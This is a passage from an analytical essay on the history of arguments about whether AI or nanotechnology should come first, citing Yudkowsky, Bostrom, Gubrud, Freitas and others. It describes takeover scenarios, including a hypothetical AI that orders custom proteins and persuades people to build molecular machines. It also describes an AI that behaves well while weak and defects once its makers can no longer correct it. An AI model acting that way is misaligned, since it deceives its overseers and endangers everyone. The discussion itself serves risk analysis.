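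Yudkowsky thought that better hardware would reduce the intelligence needed to create an AI, but not the intelligence needed to invent a theory of Friendliness, which called for understanding rather than computing power. On weak hardware, only a brilliant researcher could create an AI, and he hoped that such a person would also know how to make it Friendly. On much better hardware, any good hacker might be able to create one. With a single computer a thousand times as powerful as a brain, or a network a million times as powerful, somebody might create one by accident.

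Very abundant computing power would also let people breed AIs by directed evolution, and Yudkowsky thought such AIs would be harder to make Friendly. A project that skipped safety would then finish ahead of the others. He guessed that humanity might survive this with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred. He concluded that Friendly AI should arrive soon after computers first became powerful enough for it.

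The claim that AI becomes easier to build with time has held up fairly well. Nielsen observes that the most advanced AI systems require enormous teams, but that tiny teams with few resources can often outperform those systems a few years later. However, the argument shows only that careless AI becomes easier to build. Careful AI may become easier too, because researchers can use the extra years to improve their theories. Yudkowsky expected to improve his own theory "with time and experience". He also gave little reason to think that the people best at building AI would be best at making it safe.

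The computing-power argument strengthens the case against developing nanotechnology first. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to provide extremely fast computers, which by his reasoning would make AI easier to build carelessly. The AI risk after nanotechnology might then be above 30%, rather than slightly below it as in the table. If it were 50%, developing nanotechnology first would give only a 30% chance of survival, and developing AI first would be safer unless haste raised the AI risk above 68%.

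Whether waiting is worthwhile also depends on the danger during the wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises a simple model by Binder (2021), in which people should launch superintelligence once the yearly proportional improvement in its safety is no greater than the yearly background risk. If other technologies have a 2% chance of killing everyone each year and an AI built today has a 70% chance of being safe, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it raises the AI's chance of being safe above 0.70 / 0.98, or 71.4%. If the background risk is close to zero for the next few decades, almost any improvement in safety justifies waiting. Forecasts of nanotechnology therefore matter when delay is possible, even though the original comparison did not need them.

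### Whether anyone can choose the order

Bostrom wrote that people can affect how fast technologies develop and potentially the order in which they arrive, though he added that how much influence they have depends on who "we" are. Yudkowsky had criticised Joy for writing that "we" should give up technologies, as if humanity could act as one. The same objection applies to choosing which technology comes first.

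He answered it with a policy he called selective support, which means choosing which technology you want developed first and supporting its development. He argued that a campaign for regulation achieves nothing until it has enough political power, whereas each additional supporter of a technology speeds it up a little. The Singularity Institute followed this policy by starting its own Friendly AI project and urging other projects to take Friendliness seriously.

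A supporter can therefore only change the odds that AI comes first. On the table's figures, raising that chance by ten percentage points adds 2.3 points to the chance of survival. If each order is equally likely, cutting the AI risk by ten points in both columns adds almost eight. Someone who accepts the whole argument might still do more good by making AI safer than by making it arrive sooner.

Speed may also undermine safety when several groups are competing. Yudkowsky proposed a "controlled ascent", in which a self-improving AI lets its programmers keep up. In one example, after 50,000 unobserved improvements the AI stops pursuing further growth and calls the programmers. If the total still reaches 51,000, it puts itself into stasis until they arrive. But he advised a project with close rivals to make the ascent fast, so that a less careful project could not overtake it. This precaution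 would then be weakest in a close race, when programmers would also have the most reason to cut other corners.

He thought this problem was manageable because he expected Friendliness to take less than a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI, so a careful project would not fall far behind. He did not want a regulator to enforce care, because he doubted that a committee would understand the theory better than the leading researchers did. He compared such regulation to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code built from separate, self-contained parts. A programmer who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked modular.

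The people racing to build AI would then decide when to launch it, and they may accept more risk than everyone else would. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* weighs the risk of launching AI against the other dangers people face while they wait. It finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles. They might respond to better safety techniques by launching sooner, which would cancel some of the benefit.

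### Whether safe AI would control other technologies

The argument depends on safe AI making nanotechnology much less dangerous. It might do so by shortening the dangerous period, as Bostrom pointed out. If the gap between replicators and defences lasted ten years, with a 5% risk each year, the total risk would be about 40%. If a superintelligence did the research ten times as fast, the gap would last one year and the risk would fall to 5%. These are the two nanotechnology figures in the table.

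The calculation assumes that attackers do not also speed up. If they too work ten times as fast, they fit ten years of attempts into the single year, and the risk stays at about 40%. Nielsen makes this objection to Bostrom and adds that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. With the table's other figures unchanged, developing AI first is still better only if the later nanotechnology risk is below about 38%.

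Yudkowsky avoided the problem by supposing that the AI itself would favour defence. In his modest version, Friendly AIs of roughly human ability work alongside people. One employed in nanotechnology would gladly design defences but refuse to design weapons. Others would give less biased advice in political debates, and some might make decisions that people kept getting wrong through self-interest. They would probably help, but they could not guarantee safety. Yudkowsky imagined a near-human AI telling an employer who wanted something unethical to buy a simpler, tool-like AI, and a weapons designer could do the same.

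In the strong version, which Yudkowsky called the Sysop Scenario, a single AI acts as the operating system of the solar system. People can do whatever they like with their share of matter, but the AI refuses any command that would harm somebody. Yudkowsky thought this might be necessary because sooner or later one of many independent superintelligences would be an aggressor. If defences turned out to be impenetrable, a ruler could also torture people behind them and nobody could intervene. He left the choice to the AI, which he said should reject the scenario if the facts showed that the scenario would not help.

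An AI that could do all this would remove most of the danger from nanotechnology, but a mistake in its design would be correspondingly hard to survive. The Sysop's protection therefore did not come with the lower risk of the modest AIs. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might have no rivals and could probably develop weapons able to disarm a nuclear power safely. He also warned that its makers might build it to serve only themselves. Such an AI could prevent nanotechnological war and still leave everyone else under the permanent control of a small group.

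### The exception for uploading

Bostrom allowed one main exception to developing superintelligence before nanotechnology. If it was important to reach superintelligence by uploading, or copying human minds, instead of writing an AI, it might be better to develop nanotechnology first because it would make uploading much easier.

On the table's figures, the uploading exception would not justify developing nanotechnology first even if uploading removed all the later risk from AI, because the chance of surviving nanotechnology is only 60%, while the chance of surviving both technologies is 66.5% if AI comes first. If developing AI first carries a 50% risk, nanotechnology should come first only if uploading reduces the later AI risk to below about 21%. Bostrom had some reason to doubt that it would, since he listed a runaway upload among his shrieks. The exception is most useful to people who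 think that AI is very dangerous, nanotechnology is fairly safe, and human values usually survive both copying and a great increase in power.

### Differential technological development

Bostrom presented developing superintelligence before nanotechnology as an application of a more general policy, differential technological development. Since bans don't fully stop development, he argued, people should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and sensors while delaying biological weapons. He considered an advance that helped attack and defence equally to be neutral, unless a responsible country made it and so increased its lead over possible enemies. He also wanted to speed up information technology and methods of increasing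 human intelligence. Yudkowsky's selective support involved only speeding up technologies, whereas Bostrom also wanted to slow some down.

Nielsen doubts that the category of defensive technology is clear enough to guide funding decisions. A missile shield looks defensive, but it may encourage its owner to strike first by reducing the fear of retaliation, as would a shield against nanotechnological weapons. Computer implants in the brain might help people keep up with AI, or let companies and governments control the people who have them. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who keeps it from the other side. He found that well-informed people often said it was obvious whether such technologies were defensive, but gave opposite answers.

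Nielsen's most striking example is superintelligence, which Bostrom had named as a technology especially worth promoting. Nielsen suspects that few people in 2024 would count work on it as differential technological development. He wonders whether people classify technologies by the dangers they hear most about, which came from nanotechnology in 2002 and from AI by 2024. Yet he has gradually come to think it plausible that people will need superintelligence to develop adequate defences. He recommends that independent groups keep re-examining which technologies reduce risk, because the answer can change.

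Bostrom became more cautious. In a review of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) complained that it favoured slowing AI and gave too little attention to AI's power to protect people from other technologies. Goertzel proposed an "AGI Nanny", an AI that would police dangerous technologies while people developed more advanced AI at a measured pace. He admitted that this would be a kind of police state, but hoped that compassionate ethics and material abundance would make it unlike earlier ones. He also thought it made little sense to stop only AI or only nanotechnology, because each could help defend against the others. His case rests on his own estimates that AI is not very likely to kill everyone and is quite likely to protect people from terrorists with other advanced weapons. He criticised Bostrom's support for the opposite estimates as weak, but offered little more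 for his own.

By 2026 the two originators of the argument were on opposite sides. Bostrom reports that Yudkowsky, with Nate Soares, now wants a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. In 2001 Yudkowsky had dismissed such a ban as impossible. Bostrom thinks the pair still favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. If so, they still assume that people will face it eventually, but no longer that waiting does not help.

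Bostrom again defends developing superintelligence fairly soon, partly because it could counter new biological weapons and help prevent wars. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In many of the cases he models, he recommends moving quickly until the capability exists, then pausing briefly before full deployment. He hopes that safety work during the pause will reduce the remaining risk. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances.

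The 2026 case, unlike the one Bostrom made in 2002, concerns the lifespans of people already alive. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so launching it increases life expectancy if the chance of universal death is below 97%. A 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years. For the survival of the species, however, a 97% risk would be a terrible choice unless the other dangers were almost as certain to be fatal. According to an introductory note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the original plan included an analysis of the timing that would minimise existential risk, but this is now left for future work that "might never get done".

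## Nanotechnology specialists and the case for putting nanotechnology first, 2000–2008

Yudkowsky and Bostrom got much of their understanding of nanotechnology's dangers from specialists in the field, and Bostrom relied on several of them when he ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. The specialists rarely compared nanotechnology with AI. They mostly asked which of nanotechnology's dangers was worst, and between 2000 and 2008 their emphasis shifted from a grey goo accident to war.

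### Rules for replicators

In February 1999 the Foresight Institute helped run a workshop in Monterey, California, that drafted safety guidelines for molecular nanotechnology. Drexler, Peterson and Merkle took part, and Freitas later reviewed the draft. Joy joined a discussion of it in May 2000, a month after his essay appeared, and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. The version Foresight published that June proposes cheaper insurance for developers who follow the rules.

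The central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines suggest using the broadcast architecture, making the machines depend on chemicals that do not occur in nature, and programming them to stop on a set date. They also aim to prevent evolution. If a machine carries a readable blueprint of itself, a small copying error may produce a slightly different machine that still works, and the variants that spread best will multiply. Foresight therefore recommended encrypting the blueprint so that any error scrambles it and the copy fails.

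These rules could help laboratories avoid accidents but would not stop a government from building a weapon. The workshop's participants did not endorse a treaty, because they feared that a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it, while countries that obeyed fell behind. Their model was the American guidelines on recombinant DNA from the 1970s, which privately funded laboratories had followed voluntarily. This precedent is much less encouraging for restraining states than for preventing accidents, because the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme.

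### How fast grey goo could spread

Freitas (2000) described *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* as a first effort to analyse grey goo quantitatively. He worked at Zyvex, the company whose openness had worried Yudkowsky. He estimated that the simplest machine able to live off natural biomass would contain about 70 million atoms and take about 100 seconds to copy itself. The descendants of one such machine could consume the biosphere in a little over two hours if nothing slowed them down.

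The machines would also have to travel. If the wind carried them at 10 metres per second from a single starting point, they would need about a month to cover the globe. An attacker could shorten this time by releasing them in many places at once. They would need six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced sites, or 40 minutes from a million.

Heat is a stricter limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of these machines would release about 100 megajoules, roughly five times the energy released by burning a kilogram of wood. The Earth can lose extra heat only by getting warmer. Once the temperature reaches the highest the machines can tolerate, or the highest they can cause without attracting attention, each doubling takes about twice as long as the one before, because it releases twice as much heat and can't release it any faster.

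If the replicators warm the surface by about 19°C, they reach the heat limit after converting only 0.001% of the biomass, and the last 17 doublings take about seven months. If they keep the warming to about 4°C, which Freitas considered near the threshold for immediate detection, the process takes about 20 months. These times depend on the assumed 100 megajoules. Drexler thought that a thousandth of that energy might be enough in theory, and then the final doubling could take less than 20 minutes without boiling the Earth's water. Freitas knew of no design that efficient.

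He also considered replicators that grow on something other than living things and destroy the biosphere indirectly.

| Scenario | Source of material and energy | Speed | Possible warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey plankton | methane and carbon dioxide in and under the sea | not estimated | warmer water near the seabed once there are about 20,000 tonnes of machines |
| Grey dust | carbon dioxide in the air, powered by sunlight | blocks the sun in about 2 days | 3.5 hours between blocking 1% of sunlight and blocking all of it |
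| Grey lichens | rock, powered by sunlight | at least 2.6 years to equal the mass of life on land | machines in soil samples |

Freitas concluded that all the scenarios appeared to allow early detection, but the grey dust would leave very little time. He proposed clearing the air with fine nets carried by defensive nanomachines. A million sites, each launching 88 kg of them, could sweep the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours, which would be too slow if the alarm came three and a half hours before the dust darkened the sky. Better monitors might detect the dust at one hundred-millionth of full cover, but that would give only about 14 hours' warning. The defenders could still catch up after the sky went dark, because the dust runs on sunlight and would stop growing exponentially once it had blocked the light.

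Freitas thought grey goo highly unlikely to arise purely by accident, because its designers would have to solve many difficult problems. He considered deliberate attacks harder to handle. An attacker's machines could multiply quietly and then switch to destruction, like those in Kurzweil's two-stage attack. While they were multiplying, the defenders would have an advantage, because destroying a machine takes less effort than building one. Once the destruction started, the outcome would depend mainly on how many defensive machines were already in place. Freitas calculated that checking every non-bacterial cell on Earth about once a year would take 10^21 monitoring machines. They would occupy only about 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 gigawatts, or 0.1% of the power people then generated.

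This defence requires nanotechnology as advanced as the attacker's, and somebody has to deploy it first. Bostrom doubted this would happen in time. Freitas recommended starting early, with an immediate international moratorium on free-foraging artificial replicators, infrared monitoring by satellite and a long research programme on countermeasures. Joy criticised this kind of defence again in late 2000. Freitas and Merkle replied in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that attempts to block the research would fail and mostly slow the responsible groups working on defences.

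In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, posted to the Extropians list, Finney (2000) had several concerns about Freitas's paper but thanked him for bringing hard numbers to a debate too often about generalities. The numbers describe what nanomachines could do if they existed, but not how likely anyone is to build or release them, so they are not enough to rank nanotechnology against other risks by probability.

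### Factories without free replicators

By 2004 Drexler thought nobody needed to build free-roaming assemblers. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a paper in the journal *Nanotechnology*, he and Chris Phoenix argued that factories could do the work instead. In *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), Phoenix had described how such factories might operate. Small assemblers would each build a "nanoblock", big enough to hold a computer or a motor but small enough for one assembler to finish in a few hours. Simple robotic equipment would then join the blocks into larger products, including more factories.

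The machines in such a factory don't need to be able to move around, feed on natural materials or mutate. In a 2004 revision of its guidelines, the Foresight Institute compared a machine taken out of the factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that someone could still build a runaway replicator, though it would be very difficult and there would be little incentive to do it. They wanted a ban on anything resembling one. They considered other weapons a greater problem because these would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment.

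Factories that build more factories remove most of the accident risk but still multiply exponentially, and a government could switch all of them to making weapons.

Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that fear of grey goo had hampered public debate and diverted attention from strategic competition. He was probably not just protecting his field's reputation, since predicting an arms race is unlikely to reassure the public. The concern about war was also much older than this dispute. *Unbounding the Future* (1991), a book available on the Foresight Institute's website, includes a scenario in which several countries secretly develop nanotechnology as a first-strike weapon.

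### Why an arms race might end in war

Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, had made the most detailed military argument in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, the 1997 conference paper that Yudkowsky praised. He was concerned with how quickly countries could build large numbers of weapons. He had little interest in exotic weapons such as germs that kill people with particular DNA, which he thought would be useless against an enemy whose war machine did not depend on people.

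If replicating systems can double in about fifteen minutes, as Gubrud supposed, a country that starts one doubling late has half its rival's forces, and one that starts an hour late has a sixteenth. The late starter can catch up once both sides run short of materials and energy, perhaps within hours, so its rival's large advantage is short-lived. Each side therefore has a reason to begin arming first and to attack while it is ahead. Nuclear arsenals create less of this pressure because a country that can already destroy its enemy gains little from more warheads.

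Gubrud also thought more weapons would make a surprise attack more effective. He expected rival machines to fill the oceans and the space around the Earth until they were close together everywhere. An attacker could send its order in advance and strike at every point at once, while the victim's warning could travel no faster than light. With more machines, enemies would be closer together and an attack would take less time. Submarines had made the Cold War more stable because they could hide and retaliate, but Gubrud thought tiny sensors would make anything so large impossible to hide.

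He was less certain about nuclear deterrence. Nanotechnology might let a country dig shelters for its whole population in a few days, mass-produce missile interceptors and send insect-sized saboteurs into enemy arsenals. But it could also produce nuclear warheads by the million, and radiation would be especially damaging to nanomachines. He thought the result might be a new balance of terror, more frightening than the old one and perhaps still unstable.

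Gubrud thought a leading country would be at most a few years ahead, and that its politicians would probably not dare to attack a nuclear power. This does not fit easily with his arithmetic, because with fifteen-minute doublings even a day's lead would be enormous. His answer was partly that early systems would be slower and would need special facilities and materials. If so, countries would have some time to agree on limits before the most unstable stage. He wanted inspections to show that nobody was preparing for mass production, a treaty against space weapons and eventually a single international security system. He also dismissed den Otter's wish to escape into space, because the war would spread there and settlers might be the first targets.

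### The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology

Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002. KurzweilAI's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* (2003) reports that the centre identified eleven significant risks, including an arms race, grey goo and cheap, tiny weapons and surveillance devices. An article on the website Nanotechnology Now explicitly ranked the dangers, calling an arms race that led to a devastating war "probably the largest as well as the earliest danger". It argued that nanotechnological weapons would be easier than nuclear weapons to develop in secret and to use. They would also be harder to stockpile, because each design would be obsolete almost immediately. A government with such weapons might feel it had to use them or lose their advantage.

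In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005), Treder added that countries able to make everything at home would no longer need trade and so have less reason to stay on good terms. Gubrud had made a similar argument. The Foresight guidelines suggest the opposite, that abundance would reduce conflicts over scarce resources. Both could happen. Gubrud expected countries to stop depending on one another's goods, which would remove one cause of war, just as new technology opened the oceans, space and Antarctica to competing claims, which would create another.

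Phoenix and Treder contributed the chapter on nanotechnology to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. *Small Machines, Big Choices*, their conference abstract on the same subject, lists an arms race leading to global war first, followed by economic and social disruption, worldwide oppressive government, environmental damage and "radically enhanced intelligences". It does not name grey goo. Participants in the 2008 Oxford survey also worried more about nanotechnology weapons than accidents, giving weapons a median 5% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and an accident 0.5%.

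The case for ranking nanotechnology first changed when the main concern shifted from accidents to war. A war might be much more likely than a grey goo accident, but it might also leave many survivors, whereas grey goo would leave none. The book's editors counted any disaster that killed ten million people as a global catastrophe, a far lower standard than extinction. The arms-race argument, if convincing, is therefore a good reason to rank nanotechnology high among causes of catastrophe, but ranking it high among existential risks requires a separate argument that the war would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

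### The place of AI

AI rarely comes up in the work on grey goo. The Foresight guidelines do not mention it, and Freitas names it only once, in a list of technologies whose dangers others had been discussing. Phoenix's factory needs only simple robotics to assemble its blocks. These specialists were not writing about AI, so none of this shows that they thought it was safe.

Gubrud gave AI a much larger role. He was already using the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, for machines that could replace people in almost any industrial or military task. He pointed out that people had limited earlier arms races by getting tired, making mistakes and resisting senseless wars, and that an automated war machine would have no such limits. He thought AI could lead to essentially the same dangers as nanotechnology even if assemblers proved unworkable, although ordinary factories would reproduce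 themselves much more slowly than molecular ones.

Gubrud thought the worst case might be for nanotechnology to arrive together with advanced AI, or after the AI's software had been developed, because AI would speed up the design of nanomachines and nanotechnology would supply enormous computing power. If assemblers came before advanced AI, the world might have more time to understand the implications of self-replicating factories. A few years later, Yudkowsky and Bostrom recommended almost the reverse order. They hoped that a safe superintelligence would restrain everyone who had nanotechnology, whereas Gubrud imagined rival states each using AI to arm themselves. Developing AI first looks much better if there is one AI that everyone can trust than if competing militaries each control their own.

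Gubrud also knew Vinge's argument that machines might escape human control. He found that frightening, but was more afraid of superhuman technology "committed to warfare and divided against itself". He thought the main danger was the world's political division, which both technologies made worse.

Treder and Phoenix counted enhanced intelligence among the dangers that molecular manufacturing would produce. *New nanotechnology analysis* (2006) lists eleven essays that their centre published in a collection that year, including one by J. Storrs Hall on whether AI is near a takeoff point. If nanotechnology provided the computers for a hostile superintelligence, the resulting disaster could be classed under either technology, as could Bostrom's runaway upload.

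### Whether the machines could work

All these arguments depend on molecular manufacturing being possible, which Smalley denied. In December 2003 Drexler and Smalley debated this in four letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Smalley had two main objections. A chemical reaction involves several atoms in a very small space, and a machine that controlled all of them would need more "fingers" than could fit there. The fingers would also be too sticky, because atoms would bond to them and not let go at the right place.

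Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said his machines would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, and that cells already contain ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins by following instructions. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but said such tools work in water and could not make materials such as steel or silicon. Drexler answered that his factories would use dry mechanical systems instead of enzymes. Smalley thought that pushing molecules together mechanically would not make them react as intended. He also accused Drexler of frightening children with stories about self-replicating robots.

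The Foresight Institute treated Smalley's acceptance of enzyme-like tools as an important concession. The New Atlantis (2004) judged that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology. But the absence of such a case did not show how to build the machines he proposed. Ribosomes prove that molecular machines can assemble some products from instructions, but Smalley objected that those products do not include most of the materials Drexler wanted. If Smalley was right, the achievable machines would resemble living cells, and much of their danger would count as a biotechnology risk.

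The predicted schedule was another problem. According to KurzweilAI's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), Phoenix had "very little doubt" that the technology would arrive within three decades, by 2033. He thought it might take only ten years, until 2013, because it would be so useful and was becoming easier to develop. Its usefulness would give people a reason to attempt it but would not make the chemistry easier. In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (2018), Umbrello and Baum found that the technology did not exist and might not be feasible, though they expected dramatic effects if it was.

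The less likely molecular manufacturing is to arrive, the lower the risk it poses. If it has a one-in-four chance of arriving by 2100 and would bring a 20% chance of catastrophe, the risk by then is at most 5%. Doubts about feasibility weaken Gubrud's argument less, because he thought AI could cause a similar arms race without assemblers. Someone who accepts both his military reasoning and Smalley's chemical objections to assemblers should still worry about war, but would have to count it as an AI risk.

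## Yudkowsky, 2002–2008: AI as the risk that decides the others

While the nanotechnology specialists were shifting their concern from accidents to war, Yudkowsky stopped treating AI mainly as a way to survive nanotechnology. In a chapter he drafted in 2006 and published in 2008, he called smarter-than-human intelligence "probably the single most dangerous risk we face". He still believed a well-made AI could protect people from almost everything else. But he had decided that making one well was much harder than he had thought, and that a badly made one would probably kill everyone.

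### The change of mind in late 2002

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates the change to late 2002. He looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that they would have killed everyone if built, provided they were coherent enough to do anything. He had never been close to running such a program, but he took no comfort from that, because he had intended to write one. He also thought that announcing he had almost destroyed the world would make him sound too important.

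By his own account, Yudkowsky had earlier held two more comfortable views. At first he accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but assumed that if people lived to see the Singularity, it would be too intelligent to go wrong. Later, in *Creating Friendly AI*, he accepted that somebody had to design an AI's goals with care, but he didn't really believe that he might fail. He compares his attitude to that of teenagers who know that car crashes happen and still don't wear seat belts.

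His posts from 1999 and 2000 are consistent with this, since he gave AI roughly even odds of being fatal and still concluded that people should hurry. In 2008 he thought arguments of this kind had misled him. "I was not being graded on a curve," he wrote, meaning that the best available project could still kill everyone. His new rule was to wait until he knew it was safe to proceed. He stopped claiming to be ready to write code and lost status among people trying to build AGI as a result.

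Yudkowsky wrote this account six years after the event, and a message from the time does little to confirm it. A reader of the post quoted the message, dated 9 December 2002, in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see organisations pursue human intelligence enhancement. He offered his ideas to anyone with at least $100 million a year and a way around the legal problems with American drug regulators. But he said humanity was not paying enough attention to support such projects, and "Moore's Law goes on ticking", so computers would keep getting faster in the meantime. The reader could not tell whether Yudkowsky wrote this before or after his change of mind. The message does suggest that he had chosen AI partly because a small group could afford that route to smarter minds.

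Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected to the new rule in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. He argued that a group that insisted on solving Friendliness before building anything would probably not finish first, and so would not affect the outcome. He wanted to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, whoever built it.

Whether a careful project should hurry depends on how likely its AI would then be to be safe, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that the project has a 10% chance of finishing first and a 90% chance of building a safe AI if it does, while its rivals' AIs have a 5% chance of being safe. Humanity then has a 13.5% chance of survival. If hurrying raises the project's chance of finishing first to 50%, hurrying is better as long as its AI has more than a 22% chance of being safe. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, defended Yudkowsky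 by arguing that safety is a very small target and that a design slightly off misses it completely. If he was right, a hurried design's chance of being safe would be far below 22%. He conceded that a plan with a known 1% chance of success would be worth trying if disaster were otherwise 99.9% likely.

Yudkowsky's estimate of the difficulty had changed, but he still thought that AI would influence humanity's future more than anything else. He kept revising his work on the problem. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he joked that the text would not be badly out of date until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, but the insight came two days later. The paper proposed, roughly, that a Friendly AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and use that to decide what to do.

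### Intelligence as the source of other technologies

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky 2006) is the fullest statement of the new view. A draft is dated 31 August 2006, and the paper was published as a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). When Yudkowsky announced the paper, he called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people who linked to *Creating Friendly AI* to link to the paper instead.

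Yudkowsky (2006) first argues that people underestimate intelligence because they think of the differences between one person and another, such as a professor and a chief executive. People who think this way may say that intelligence is no match for a gun, overlooking that intelligence produced guns. Humans had no great advantage in claws or teeth, and they came to dominate other species by inventing things that those species could not understand. On a scale from an amoeba to a human, he puts the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point, and he sees little reason to expect that an AI that passed this point would stop just beyond it.

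He also cites an experiment in which Barrett and Keil told subjects stories about Uncomp, a computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. When the subjects retold the stories, they still tended to describe the computer as if it had human limitations. Yudkowsky concludes that people picture AI as human even when they consciously believe otherwise. This would help explain why they might expect a hostile AI to be no worse than a hostile genius.

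Much of Yudkowsky's argument concerns speed. Signals in the fastest nerve fibres travel at 150 metres per second, about half a millionth of the speed of light. He infers that a brain could physically run a million times faster than ours, getting through a year of thought in 31 seconds. An AI would need fast tools to act at that speed, and he sketches how it might get them. The AI works out how to design proteins, emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and persuades or pays somebody to mix the contents of the vials that arrive. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that builds better ones. He guesses this might take a week, in which the AI could do more than 19,000 years of thinking.

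In 1999 he had feared that people would use nanotechnology to kill one another before AI could help. Here the AI invents nanotechnology as a tool for itself, so much of the danger he once assigned to nanotechnology becomes part of the danger from AI. The later machines in this version might still be impossible, but Smalley's doubts about assemblers weaken it less, because the first machines are made of protein and work in water, as Smalley thought such machines must.

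The whole story is no more likely than its least likely step. If it has five steps and each has an 80% chance of working, the chance that all five work is about 33%. Yudkowsky warns about this, and replies that a mind which found one path blocked would look for another. That is reasonable, but it does not show that every path would be quick. Some things take time to learn because they depend on experiments, such as growing cells, that faster thinking does not speed up.

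These claims are about how much good or harm an AI could do, and so about how severe an AI disaster would be and how valuable success would be. They leave open how soon anyone will build such an AI and how likely it is to be hostile.

### The fission pile and the sudden jump

Yudkowsky next argues that an AI might suddenly become much more intelligent, mainly because a program able to improve its own design also gets better at improving it. The idea of a seed AI rests on the same reasoning. To explain why steady research might produce an abrupt result, he describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942.

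The team stacked layers of graphite and uranium. The reaction would die away if k, the average number of further fissions that each fission caused, was below 1, and would keep growing if k was above 1. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th layer and the 57th. The 57th layer was like the others, but adding it made a self-sustaining reaction possible. Getting to that point took years of slow work, while the reaction that followed ran at the speed of neutrons.

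Yudkowsky suggests that self-improvement may have a similar threshold. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 more, one improvement produces a total of

1 / (1 − 0.9994) ≈ 1,667

and then the process stops. If each leads to 1.0006 more, there is no limit. The number of improvements in each round doubles about every 1,155 rounds, which could be a short time for a fast machine.

The comparison shows that a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect, but the physics of the pile kept k roughly constant, and nothing guarantees that k would stay constant for ideas. Suppose that each improvement leads to 1.5 more at first, and that this number falls by a tenth every round because the AI finds the easy improvements first. By the fifth round the number is below 1, so the process peaks at about 2.7 times its original rate and then fades. Hanson raised other objections to a sudden jump.

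Yudkowsky gives further reasons to expect a sharp jump in AI's intelligence. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzees' brains, with about six times as much prefrontal cortex, yet humans went from caves to skyscrapers in a very short time by evolutionary standards. An AI that reached a certain competence might take over a great many other computers at once. Or a promising demonstration might attract another $100 million and a thousand times as much hardware, though he doubts that this would make the AI close to a thousand times as intelligent.

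In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, Yudkowsky concludes that sharp jumps are "possible, likely, and constitute the dominant probability". This is the chapter's clearest claim about probability, but it applies only once somebody has built a suitable AI. He also calls a jump the conservative assumption, much as an engineer designing a bridge assumes a heavy load. That is good advice for a designer, but it is not evidence that a jump will happen, and someone comparing AI with other risks needs an estimate of how likely one is.

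### No survivors to learn from the mistake

If the jump happens, the AI's goals determine what follows. Yudkowsky thinks an AI with molecular machines could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goals. He does not expect it to hate people, but unless its goals specifically protect them, "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". He had divided the ways of getting the goals wrong into two kinds. In a philosophical failure, the programmers succeed in building something that nobody should want, such as an AI with a fixed commitment to their favourite political system. In a technical failure, the program does not do what they think it does.

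Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with a story about the US Army, which he said might be apocryphal. Researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did perfectly on photographs held back for testing, then failed when the Pentagon tried it. The pictures with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky used the story against a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, who wanted machines to learn to recognise human happiness and value it above all. Yudkowsky argued that an AI trained on smiling faces might behave well while it was weak, because pleasing people was the only way it could get smiles. Once it was powerful, it might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that the comparison did not apply to this kind of learning in general,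 and that he had already replaced the proposal with one in which people's expressions of agreement help to train the machine.

An AI of this sort would pass every test its makers could give it and fail only when they could no longer correct it. Yudkowsky therefore rejects any safety plan that depends on threatening the AI, or on watching or rewriting it against its will. In his view, such precautions may be useful as extras, but the only essential protection is an AI that does not want to hurt anyone.

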